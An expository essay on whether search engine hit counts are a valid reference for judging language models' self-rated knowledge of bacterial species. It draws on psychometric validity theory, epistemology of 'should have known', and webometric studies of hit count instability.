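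*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt on the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among the candidates it selected. The web alignment score has the same weakness when a model uses NA well, because it covers only the order of the species the model rates. At the extreme, a model could rate *E. coli* Extensive and *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* Limited, answer NA for everything else, and score a perfect 1.

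The scores of gpt-4 and gpt-4o-mini therefore refer to different sets of species. gpt-4's frequent NA answers raised its score if it resembled model B, but lowered it if it resembled model A. One could find out roughly which by asking gpt-4 to rate the species it marked NA, using a prompt without that option. To compare the two models, it would be enough to compute both correlations over the species that both rated.

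Restriction of range also matters to people who use the ratings. The rho of 0.704 covers species with anywhere from 4 hits to 118 million, and much of it comes from easy comparisons between famous and obscure species. It could be much lower among species with a few hundred to a few thousand hits, where a microbiologist is more likely to need help.

### Random error in ratings and hit counts

Random error in either measurement usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Its size depends on the reliability of the measurements, meaning how closely repeated measurements agree. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, defines reliability as the variance of the true quantity divided by the variance of the measured one. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in the measurements is real and 30% is error.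 Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between a model's ratings and the amount of text about each species is 0.8. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and the hit counts 0.7, the observed correlation is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$. With these hit counts, the observed correlation could not exceed $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ even if the ratings were perfectly reliable and perfectly correlated with the amount of text.

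Unreliable hit counts can't easily explain the gap between gpt-4 and gpt-4o-mini, because both models' ratings are compared with the same counts. Error in the counts would lower both correlations by a similar factor, apart from differences in which species each model rated. If unreliable ratings were the whole explanation, gpt-4o-mini's ratings would have to be about a quarter as reliable as gpt-4's, since $(0.362/0.704)^2 \approx 0.26$. That difference seems large for models run at temperature zero, where repeating a prompt should usually give the same rating. It would be less surprising if reliability were measured by rewording the prompt.

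One can also reverse the formula, dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$ to estimate the true one. But the reliabilities are also estimates, and their errors carry over to the result. In an example from Moss, two questionnaires that measured the self-image of 488 schoolchildren had a correlation of 0.57 and reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55. The corrected correlation is 1.03, which is impossible. Moss's method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1, so the two questionnaires might measure the same thing or only similar things.

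For rank correlations, the formula holds only approximately. An error of a thousand hits would not change the rank of *E. coli*, but it could move *Q. xiamenensis* past many species. The effect on rho therefore depends on how close the species' hit counts are to each other where the errors occur, which the two reliabilities do not reflect.

Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, tested the effect in simulations with normally distributed data. The true rho was 0.485. They gave both variables errors with half the variance of the true values, so each had a reliability of 0.67. The observed rho was about a third too low, as Spearman's formula predicts. Hit counts may behave differently, because errors in a search engine's estimates might depend on a species' true number of pages.

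Errors can also push a correlation up. The formula assumes that errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Kitagawa and colleagues derive an approximation for rho that includes a term for related errors, which raises the observed correlation when the errors tend to go in the same direction. Species names could easily produce such errors. When biologists have renamed a bacterium, as with *Metamycoplasma arthritidis*, the hit count for the new name misses older pages, and a model that learned about the species under its old name may rate the new one too low. The hit count and the rating would then agree, but both would understate how much biologists have written about the species.

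## What could "ought to know" mean, and how is a reference validated?

You have to decide what a model's ratings should match before choosing a reference to compare them with. For example, the highest possible correlation with Google hit counts would be ideal if a model's knowledge ought to mirror the web. It would be suspicious if the ratings ought to show what the model has learned, because no model learns about thousands of species in exactly the order of their page counts.

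### Five standards and four awkward cases

"What a model ought to know about an entity" can refer to at least five things:

- Actual knowledge is what the model can state correctly when someone asks.
- Learnable knowledge is what a good learner could have picked up from the same training text.
- The public record is what people have documented and made available, whether or not it was in the training text.
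- Specialist knowledge is what a competent expert in the field knows.
- User needs are the facts that people who consult the model require.

Unlike the other items, actual knowledge is on the list because an honest rating ought to match it. It makes little sense to say that a model ought to have knowledge it already has.

For *E. coli* and a good model, all five standards point to a rating of Extensive. They come apart in less convenient cases:

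| Case | Actual knowledge | Learnable knowledge | Public record | Specialist knowledge | User needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species newer than the training text | NA | NA | Limited | Limited | High for a hospital that finds it in a patient |
| Much-discussed entity with few recorded facts | Limited | Limited | Limited in facts, Extensive in pages | Limited | Mainly to learn that little is known |
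| Obscure entity with one complete monograph | Anything from NA to Extensive | Extensive if the training text included the monograph | Extensive in facts, Limited in pages | Extensive | High for a few people |
| Well-documented entity that the model fails on | Limited | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive | High for many people |

If biologists describe a species in 2026 and a model's training text ends in 2025, the model should answer NA. It might guess correctly that a new *Streptomyces* grows in filaments, but only based on what is known about the genus. A search engine will find pages about the species that were written after the training text ends, so hit counts are a poor guide to what the model ought to know.

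Much has been written about Satoshi Nakamoto, the name used by Bitcoin's unidentified creator, but few facts are recorded. A model may have trained on a vast number of pages about Nakamoto without encountering a confirmed date of birth, because there isn't one. A rating based on the number of pages would be Extensive, while one based on the number of recorded facts would be Limited.

The opposite happens if a single 300-page monograph covers everything about an obscure bacterium. The hit count is close to zero, so the rating under Template 3 would be Limited, even though a specialist who has read the book knows a great deal. A model trained on the book may have retained much of it or almost nothing.

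The last case is the most troublesome for the web alignment score. Suppose a small model gets most questions about *Bacillus subtilis* wrong. A rating of Limited for its own knowledge would be accurate, but would tend to lower the score because the species has a high hit count. A rating of Extensive would tend to raise the score but mislead the user.

### Knowing and reporting

The duty to know something is separate from the duty to report accurately how much one knows. A chemist who has forgotten most of organic chemistry may know less than the job requires, but is truthful in admitting to having forgotten it. The small model that rates *B. subtilis* Limited fails only the duty to know, if it has that duty at all. A model that can answer nearly every question about an obscure species, but rates it Limited because few people have heard of it, fails only the duty to report.

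Calibration is about reporting, so a model's self-rated knowledge level should be judged against what it actually knows. The other four standards are better for judging the training, such as whether a developer should have included more microbiology. Prompts like Template 3 are an exception because they ask about the published research, so an accurate answer should match the public record.

Hit counts could still serve as an indirect estimate of actual knowledge. They would have to reflect the amount of text on the web, which would have to reflect the amount in the training data, which in turn would have to reflect what the model learned. If each of these three links has a correlation of 0.8 and hit counts are related to actual knowledge only through them, the correlation between hit counts and actual knowledge is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

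### When should someone have known?

Philosophers have examined when ignorance counts as a failing. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, argues that a person sometimes should have known a fact even though the evidence they had at the time could not have told them. This happens when three conditions hold:

1. Other people have, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what the person knows.
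2. The person can meet that expectation only by knowing the fact.
3. The person does not know it.

Such expectations often come with a role. A review of Goldberg's book *To the Best of Our Knowledge* uses the example of general practitioners whom others expect to read every issue of the *British Medical Journal*. Suppose a doctor skips an issue that warns about a drug and still believes the drug is safe. On Goldberg's view, the belief is improper even though it fits all the evidence the doctor has. *Normative expectations in epistemology* (Goldberg, 2021) lists other expectations, including that someone has finished an inquiry or consulted an expert.

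A legitimate expectation is more than a safe prediction. Goldberg points out that most soccer players run fast, but the rules do not require speed, so they do not entitle anyone to expect it of a player. Most models know a lot about *E. coli*, but this does not give a new model a duty to know about it. A company might create such a duty by selling a model as a reference work for hospital laboratories, though the duty would presumably fall on the company, which chooses the training text. Goldberg considers a similar case in which rubbish bins need emptying and no sanitation worker has seen them, where it is tempting to say that the sanitation department should have known.

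One objection is that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, and a model cannot know about a species that biologists described after its training. Goldberg replies that "should have known" often refers to what others may rightly expect, which can be more than the person could have done. It also need not imply blame. That may be true of what a hospital expects from a product. But such an expectation is useless for judging the model's confidence, because the model should answer NA about the new species even if the hospital was entitled to expect it to know.

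Another difficulty is deciding which expectations are legitimate. Users might come to expect a chatbot to know everything about their neighbours, but this would not give it a duty to know it. Goldberg's account excludes such expectations only if there is an independent way to identify the legitimate ones. In *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, Goldberg takes the controversial position that the norms for belief in general are based on what people may legitimately expect of one another.

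The main alternative is to judge beliefs by the evidence a person has. The Victorian mathematician William Clifford held roughly this view. Conee and Feldman defended a modern version, evidentialism, in 1985. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes them as accepting that a justified belief can result from irresponsible behaviour. On their view, a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence, however the person came by it. Critics object that this is too lenient on people who avoid looking for evidence they could have found without much effort.

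The objection is weak against a model working from memory, because it cannot go back and read more. It is much stronger against a model that has a search tool and does not use it. A benchmark should therefore specify whether the model could search.

Evidentialism fits self-ratings well, but a belief that fits the evidence may not be knowledge. In *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, Benton mentions two ways to judge a degree of belief, by how rational it is and by how accurate it is. A model that has only the name *Qipengyuania sphaerica* as evidence might be 60% confident that the cells are spherical. If they are rods, the Brier penalty is 0.36, even though that confidence was reasonable.

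Goldberg also notes that following the evidence can conflict with a rule some philosophers defend, that one should assert only what one knows. A model that states flatly that the cells are spherical follows the evidence but breaks the rule. It can satisfy both by reporting that it is guessing from the name. This is a good reason to want an accurate report even from a model that knows very little.

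### Construct validity

Nobody can directly observe how much a model knows about an entity. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. They call such attributes constructs and infer them from behaviour.

The idea of construct validity, or how well a measure captures its construct, came from an American Psychological Association committee that met from 1950 to 1954 to decide what researchers should check before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set the idea out in detail in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They wrote that construct validity is needed when no available criterion is fully adequate. If there were such a criterion, researchers could simply compare the test with it.

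They warned against treating a measure as the criterion just because it is convenient. In their example, a psychologist counts the dots in a patient's copy of a drawing to measure "compulsive rigidity" and checks the counts against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter, which is no better evidence than the dots. If the two measures agree, they probably reflect something in common, but that does not make either one the standard for the other. The same is true of self-ratings and hit counts.

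A poor criterion can still be a useful starting point. People trusted the first thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers turned out to be more consistent than human touch, and they fitted a theory of heat, so scientists stopped using touch to judge them. Hit counts might similarly help researchers develop a better reference for entity knowledge and then become unnecessary.

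For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. A simple network for entity knowledge might include these predictions:

- A model that trains on more text about a species usually learns more about it.
- A model that has learned more answers more questions correctly.
- An accurate self-rating rises when the model learns more.
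- A model with accurate self-ratings answers NA for an invented species.

If the ratings don't match one of these predictions, either the ratings or the network is wrong. If they match them all, they gain some support, but they might still reflect a different attribute, such as fame, that would produce the same results. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use such networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

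Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how valid a test is rather than a verdict that it "is valid". They give rough bounds for a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of their reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant part is $0.60^2 = 36\%$. Together, these bounds put the relevant part between 36% and 84%.

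A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an intelligence test question that correlated 0.95 with age among primary school pupils, even though intelligence scores should rise with age. A near-perfect match between self-ratings and hit counts would be suspicious for the same reason.

### Valid for what?

Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself. Hit counts, for example, might be good enough to decide which species a microbiologist should check first, but not to establish that a model is overconfident.

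Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure leaves out part of what it should cover. A hit count, for example, doesn't measure the depth of a monograph. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than what the test should measure affects the scores. It can make a test too easy, as when the name *sphaerica* reveals the shape of the cells, or too hard, as when a question uses a species' new name but the model learned about it under an old one.

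Messick also argued that the consequences of using a test are evidence about its validity. If developers trained models to get a high web alignment score, the models could learn to rate every famous species Extensive, whether or not they knew anything about it. The score would then rise while the ratings became less useful.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Correlation alone is not enough. Bathroom scales do not measure height, even though people's heights and weights are strongly correlated.

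Under this definition, hit counts cannot validly measure what a model knows. If a developer retrained a model so that it forgot everything about *B. subtilis*, the hit count would stay the same. Hit counts could still validly measure how much text the web contains about a species, if adding pages raises the count. They could also help predict what a model knows, because web pages affect both the hit count and the training text.

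The definition also suggests an experiment on self-ratings. Researchers could train a model further on one group of obscure species but not on a matched group, then compare how much its ratings changed for each. Brzezinka did a related experiment by altering a model's internal familiarity signal, although being familiar with a name is not the same as knowing facts.

The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to satisfy. A model may know a bacterium's shape but not its genome size, and it is unclear whether one underlying quantity causes both results. An overall knowledge level may be more like socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and occupation. The usefulness of such a summary depends on choosing suitable parts. Borsboom and colleagues' definition can then apply to each part, for example to whether a question about cell shape tests knowledge of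 cell shape. Messick's approach is more helpful for deciding whether the summary suits a particular use.

### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

Researchers look for several kinds of evidence about a measure:

- Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same attribute agree. A model's self-ratings should agree with its accuracy on questions about the same species.
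- Discriminant validity means that a measure agrees less with measures of other attributes. Self-ratings of knowledge should follow the model's knowledge more closely than they follow the fame of the species.
- Criterion validity means that a measure predicts an outcome that people already accept as the one that matters. If a microbiologist uses self-ratings to decide which database entries to accept, the ratings should predict how many of those entries turn out to be correct.

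*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) explains how to test for convergent and discriminant validity together. It distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. Asking a model to rate the same species twice tests reliability. Comparing its rating with its answers to factual questions is closer to a test of validity.

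Their method needs at least two attributes, each measured in at least two ways. In this invented example, the attributes are a model's knowledge of a species and the fame of the species. The model rates both, and researchers also measure knowledge with a test and fame with hit counts. The table gives the correlations:

| | Self-rated knowledge | Model's rating of fame | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
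| Model's rating of fame | 0.85 | | |
| Test accuracy | 0.45 | 0.45 | |
| Hit count | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Self-rated knowledge has a correlation of 0.45 with test accuracy, which is some evidence of convergent validity. But Campbell and Fiske require this correlation to be higher than two others, and it is lower than both. The first is the correlation between self-rated knowledge and a different attribute measured in a different way, which is 0.70 here, with hit counts as the other measure. The second is the correlation between the two attributes when both are measured in the same way, which is 0.85. The model's "knowledge" ratings therefore seem to be mostly ratings of fame. A benchmark that reported only the 0.70 would not have shown this. Campbell and Fiske also require the attributes to show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method, but testing that takes at least three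 attributes.

Real measures often fail these tests. In one study they discuss, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The scores apparently depended more on the method of measurement than on the trait.

### How benchmark authors defend their measures

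*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how papers that introduce language model benchmarks deal with construct validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed 445.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The test items came entirely from whatever datasets were readily available in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly from such datasets in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, including papers that merely suggested their design was closer to what users want.

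The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks from specialist journals and companies, so it may not represent work in microbiology.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which apply to self-rated knowledge roughly as follows:

| Recommendation | For a benchmark of self-rated knowledge levels |
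|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State whether a rating concerns the model's knowledge or the published literature |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check that differences in following the answer format do not affect the results |
| Use a representative set of items | Include obscure species with incomplete records |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report which species the original dataset leaves out |
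| Prepare for contamination | Check whether the answer key was in the training text |
| Compare models statistically | Give a margin of error for each score |
| Analyse errors | Examine the species for which ratings and reference disagree most |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the reference signal fits the chosen standard |

They illustrate the recommendations with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Researchers need similar care before treating a model's good estimate of the literature on a species as self-knowledge.

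### Putting a number on construct validity

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a statistical model for separating capabilities from benchmark scores. The starting point is a standard latent factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is a list of a language model's benchmark scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its hidden capabilities, and $e$ is error. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark is linked to each capability. Two mathematics benchmarks show convergent validity if both have positive loadings on the same capability. They show discriminant validity if a geography benchmark has a smaller loading on that capability.

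Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so a supposed capability may just reflect model size. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" therefore treats the number of parameters as an influence on each capability. It also assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, because they cannot fall much below chance or exceed 100%. Kearns fitted it to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks.

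In the ordinary version, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the new model, the largest three accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The S-shaped curve probably produced most of this improvement, since a version with the curve and no adjustment for size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, though Kearns attributes much of it to separating size from capability. The adjustment for size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity and worsened the others.

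Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task the model had not used. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$). About 70% of the average improvement came from one task. The method is promising, but this experiment does not show that it predicts better than the existing one.

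The idea of adjusting for an obvious common influence is useful for entity knowledge, where fame plays much the same role as size. A simple version is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely self-ratings $K$ and test accuracy $A$ are related among species with the same fame $F$. Taking hit counts as the measure of fame, the invented correlations above give

$$r_{KA \cdot F} = \frac{r_{KA} - r_{KF}\,r_{AF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{KF}^2)(1-r_{AF}^2)}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.70 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.16$$

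Most of the apparent self-knowledge disappears. Among equally famous species, this model's ratings would hardly help a user decide which answers to trust. Even the remaining 0.16 might partly reflect fame, because hit counts are an imperfect measure of it.

### Tests for a reference signal

The following tests apply to any candidate reference for judging self-ratings:

1. The benchmark's authors can name the standard that the signal represents, and the prompt asks the model about that same standard.
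2. Repeating the measurement gives nearly the same result.
3. The signal agrees with a different kind of measurement of the same standard.
4. It agrees less with measures of other attributes, such as fame when the standard is actual knowledge.
5. It predicts an outcome that matters to users, such as the share of correct answers, and does so among obscure entities as well as across the whole range.
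6. Changing the attribute changes the signal. If the standard is actual knowledge, a model that forgets a species should get a lower value for it.
7. It gives sensible values for new species, much-discussed entities with few facts, obscure entities with a monograph, and well-documented entities that the model fails on.
8. It can show that ratings are too high or too low, as well as whether they are in the right order.
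9. Training a model to match the signal would make its ratings more useful.

A signal that only predicts actual knowledge can fail the sixth test and still be useful for choosing which entities to check. A signal must also pass the sixth and eighth tests to show that a model's confidence is appropriate.

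## Are search engine hit counts stable and meaningful enough?

A useful reference signal has a clear meaning and gives nearly the same value each time someone measures it. Researchers doubted that hit counts met either condition long before anyone compared them with a language model's ratings. Most of the evidence comes from webometrics, a branch of information science that studies the web by counting pages, links and mentions. Webometrics researchers used hit counts to compare universities, companies and countries, so they needed to know how far they could trust them.

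### How an engine produces the number

A search engine does not read the web afresh for each query. Programs called crawlers have already downloaded pages by following links, and the engine keeps an index that lists, for each word, the pages containing it. It could in principle count every match, but that would be slow, and most people look only at the first page or two of results. It therefore makes an estimate. The details are commercial secrets, but *Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016) and *Quantitative Comparisons of Search Engine Results* (Thelwall, 2008) describe the main steps:

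1. The index is too large for one computer, so the engine divides it among many. When a query arrives, some of them may be overloaded or out of date, and the engine may not search every part.
2. The engine goes through the pages in order of general quality, with the best first. It stops when it has found a fixed number of matches, such as 1,000.
3. It extrapolates from the part it has read. If it found 1,000 matches in the first 2% of its pages, for example, it might report 50,000.
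4. It removes duplicates and near-duplicates, along with extra pages from the same website. It may do this in stages as the user moves through the results, so the number can shrink along the way.
5. It rounds the number, typically to three or four significant digits on the results page.

Extrapolation works only if the top-ranked pages mention a species about as often as the rest do. A bacterium's name probably occurs more often on university and database pages, which tend to rank highly, than on the average page. The estimate would then be too high.

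A search engine can also mistake distinct pages for near-duplicates and remove them. To save time, it may compare only page titles and the words around the search term. Databases often use one template to generate a page for each strain of a species, so an engine could treat these pages as copies even if their data differ.

Extrapolation should matter much more for famous species. If a name occurs on four pages, the engine can find all four and doesn't need to extrapolate. But engines list at most about a thousand results per query, so nobody can check Google's figure of 118 million pages for *E. coli* by counting them.

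### Nine years of daily searches

On 13 March 2006, van den Bosch and colleagues began sending the same 28 words every day to Google and Microsoft's search engine, now called Bing. Their paper covers the period up to January 2015. The words ranged from very common, such as "and", to rare, such as the Catalan "rectificació".

The researchers also had a fixed collection of 531,624 web pages, in which they could count each word exactly. This let them convert a hit count into an estimate of the size of the whole index. If a word occurs on half the pages in the collection and Google reports a million hits for it, Google's index should contain about two million pages. In general,

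$$|C| = \frac{d_C(w) \times |T|}{d_T(w)}$$

Here $|C|$ is the size of the index, $|T|$ is the size of the collection, and $d_C(w)$ and $d_T(w)$ are the numbers of pages containing the word $w$ in the index and the collection, respectively. The researchers averaged the results for the 28 words.

The estimated size of Google's index reached 49.4 billion pages in December 2011 and fell to 1.96 billion on 24 November 2014. Six weeks later it was 45.7 billion, 23 times as high. The web itself can't have grown that much in six weeks.

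The method gives only a rough estimate of absolute size. When the researchers tested it on collections of known size, its estimate was 3.6% too high for Wikipedia but 126% too high for articles from the *New York Times*. This error doesn't explain the jumps, because the 28 words and the comparison pages never changed.

Changes at Google are a better explanation. Van den Bosch and colleagues searched company blogs and a trade website for announcements about how the engines index or rank pages. Of 24 announced changes at Google, 20 coincided with a jump in the estimates, as did 6 of 12 at Bing. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since the estimates jumped so often. But Van den Bosch and colleagues also quote Google's Matt Cutts as saying that the company changes its search algorithm roughly 500 times a year, and it does not publicise most of those changes.

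The researchers conclude that these swings should worry anyone who relies on hit counts from a single date. They cite the linguist Adam Kilgarriff's verdict that "Googleology is bad science", meaning that commercial search engines behave in varying ways with no natural link to the text they index.

The swings would not affect a ranking if the counts for all words rose and fell together, and mostly they did. But from mid-2011 to the end of 2013, the index size estimated from "the" was about 20% below the average estimate, while the estimate from "basketball" was 10 to 20 billion pages above it. If the average was 40 billion, "basketball" had 1.6 to 1.9 times as many hits, relative to "the", as the comparison pages would predict. This lasted more than two years, so repeating the searches a week later would not have revealed it.

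### One search with two answers

A hit count can also change within a single search. *Hit count estimate variability for website-specific queries in search engines* (Font-Julian, Ontalba Ruipérez and Orduña Malea, 2018) gives the example of a Bing search for all pages on the US Library of Congress website. Bing reported 2,300,000 hits on the first page of results and 626 on page 50.

They then compared the hit counts on the first and last pages of results for the websites of 100 Spanish associations for people with rare diseases. For the two largest sites, Google's first page reported 79,800 and 42,700 hits. Its last page reported 567 and 569, which reversed the order of the two sites.

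Even so, the rank correlation between first-page and last-page counts was 0.90 for Google and 0.96 for Bing. Font-Julian and colleagues call these correlations misleading because many of the sites were small. The two counts were almost identical for sites with fewer than about 100 hits in Google or 1,000 in Bing, which made up 26% and 77% of the sample, respectively. For large sites, the last-page count mostly reflects the limit on how many results the engine will list. The first-page count therefore distinguishes large sites better, although nobody outside the search engine company can check it.

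These were searches for websites rather than names. In *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*, Davis (2015) searched for an exact phrase, which is more like the search in the bacterial benchmark. On 1 January 2015, Google reported about 2,840,000 results for "it is you who are mad" but listed only 40. On 19 January it reported 119,000 and listed 28. When Davis clicked the link to include similar pages, the estimate rose to 2,760,000 and the list grew to 50.

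The estimates on the two dates differ by a factor of 24, so they can't both be close to the truth. As Davis acknowledges, they might still be closer to it than the lists are.

This was only one phrase, and its words are very common, which probably makes it hard to estimate how many pages contain them in that order. Google may estimate counts for species names more accurately because they contain much rarer words. But an error of this size would place an obscure bacterium among the most famous ones. A researcher could catch such errors by going to the last page of results for any species that seems to have too many hits.

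Even two identical searches from the same computer at the same time can give different results. Thelwall and Wilkinson explain in *Search Markets and Search Results* that the engine may send them to different copies of itself, which may have different versions of the index. They also ran 17 queries in 13 English-language regional versions of Bing, three times at monthly intervals. The full lists of pages differed more between months than between regions. A benchmark should therefore report when, and preferably from where, its counts were collected.

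### Two-word names and sums that don't add up

Search engines may estimate hit counts less accurately for the benchmark's two-word queries than for the single words used in most of these studies. Uyar (2009), in *Investigation of the accuracy of search engine hit counts*, tested Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Live Search (later Bing). In all three, the share of accurate estimates fell by almost half when queries had two words instead of one.

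People outside a search company don't know the true number of matching pages, but they can check whether the company's estimates are consistent. If a search engine reports 1,000 hits for "saxophone", its hits for "saxophone" with "music" and for "saxophone" without "music" should add up to 1,000, because each page either contains "music" or doesn't.

Thelwall and Sud (2012), in *Webometric Research with the Bing Search API 2.0*, tested whether Bing's hit count for a word equals its count for pages that also contain a second word plus its count for pages that don't. They paired each of 59,545 words with one of 100 common words and ran the searches through Bing's application programming interface (API), which lets a program submit searches and receive the results. The total and the sum commonly differed by up to about 50%. For some words, excluding pages with the second word even raised the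 count.

The errors also depended on the size of the count. Bing never reported a number between about 99 and 776, so its count for any word with 500 matching pages must have been too high or too low. This may be partly because Bing removed duplicates before reporting a small count but not a large one, as earlier work by Thelwall suggested. Removing duplicates cut the number roughly in half.

Thelwall and Sud advise against drawing conclusions from differences of up to 50%. If every count could be 50% too high or too low, one species would need more than three times as many hits as another before we could be sure that it had more pages. We could be sure that *E. coli* (118 million hits) had more pages than *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (34 million), but not that it had more than *Staphylococcus aureus* (70 million).

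The test used Bing in 2011, so Google's errors today may be larger or smaller. Google had similar problems in 2005, when a search for "Chirac OR Sarkozy" returned fewer hits than one for "Chirac" alone. By 2015, Davis could no longer reproduce such contradictions, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

### How a ranking can survive unstable counts

The best evidence in favour of hit counts comes from comparisons between engines. In 2007, Thelwall submitted 1,587 words, mostly from English-language blogs, to Google, Yahoo and Live Search. On average, Google's counts were about five times Live Search's, and Yahoo's were about six times Live Search's. But the correlation between Google and Live Search was 0.96. Yahoo's correlations were lower, at 0.80 with Google and 0.83 with Live Search.

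Thelwall also cites a study of 9,330 university websites, in which the rank correlations between four engines ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Two of those engines gave counts about three times as large as the other two did.

Engines can disagree about the totals and agree about the order because part of the error is the same for every query. Let $N_i$ be the true number of pages about species $i$ and $H_{it}$ the hit count on day $t$. Then

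$$\log H_{it} = \log N_i + c_t + e_{it}$$

The term $c_t$ is the error that all species share on that day, such as the effect of a smaller index. The term $e_{it}$ is the error specific to one species. For two species on the same day, the difference between their log counts is

$$\log H_{it} - \log H_{jt} = \log \frac{N_i}{N_j} + (e_{it} - e_{jt})$$

The shared error cancels out, so it cannot change the ranking. The errors specific to each species remain, and they reverse the order of two species if they outweigh the true difference between them.

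This works only if the researcher collects all the counts at about the same time. If Google's index changes halfway through, the error shared by the species searched before the change will differ from the error shared by those searched after it. With a change as large as the one in late 2014, a species searched afterwards could rank above one searched earlier that has 20 times as many pages.

According to Thelwall, Yahoo's hit counts correlated less well with those of the other search engines because of errors affecting only 15 of the 1,587 words. Yahoo automatically corrected apparent typing errors, such as "curtian", and searched for both spellings. A rank correlation would have fallen less. Even if those 15 words had moved from one end of the ranking to the other, Spearman's rho would have dropped by only about 0.06.

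The effect of smaller errors depends on how much the species differ. Suppose that the base-10 logarithms of the true page counts have a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical species differs from the average by a factor of ten. If the specific errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a factor of about 1.6, the reliability of the counts is

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.96$$

Errors of this size would lower a correlation by only about 2%. But in a group of species with similar numbers of pages, the true values might also have a standard deviation of 0.2. The reliability would then be 0.5, and the correlation would be about 29% too low. Hit counts can therefore be good enough to separate famous species from obscure ones but much less reliable for ordering the species in between.

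The same applies to agreement between engines. Thelwall's list included both common words and rare misspellings, so many comparisons were easy. Search engines also work in similar ways, so their agreement is better evidence of reliability than of validity.

In *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set*, Nakov (2007) tested whether unstable counts affect results in practice. The task was to work out the structure of three-word phrases, such as whether "neck vein thrombosis" means thrombosis of the neck vein or vein thrombosis in the neck. A program can do this by comparing how often "neck vein" and "vein thrombosis" occur. Changing the date or the search engine sometimes affected the results noticeably, but the differences were generally not statistically significant.

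That is encouraging for tasks that depend only on which of two counts is larger. It is weaker support for ranking 3,884 species, many of which must have similar counts. Researchers could measure the specific errors directly by repeating the searches for a few hundred species a month later and comparing the two rankings, but this would miss errors as persistent as the one for "basketball".

### What would a perfectly stable count mean?

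On the benchmark's website, Münch and colleagues treat hit counts as a measure of "the actual availability of information online". Even an exact and unchanging count would measure this only loosely, because it counts pages regardless of how much information each contains. A page that only lists a species among a thousand names adds one hit, as does the paper that first describes the species in detail.

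A hit count may also include pages about something else. Thelwall and Sud note in *A comparison of methods for collecting web citation data for academic organisations* that a search for "Oxford University" also finds pages about Oxford University Press. They cite a study of 50 telecommunications companies that had to exclude five because their names were ambiguous. The problem is worse for people's names, since many people share them.

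Formal species names have an advantage here because each is designed to identify one organism. The main problem is that pages can refer to the organism in other ways. A search for the exact name *Escherichia coli* should miss pages that only use "*E. coli*", although a model can learn from those pages too. Automatic spelling correction could also mix up names that differ by one letter, such as those ending in *terra* and *terrae*.

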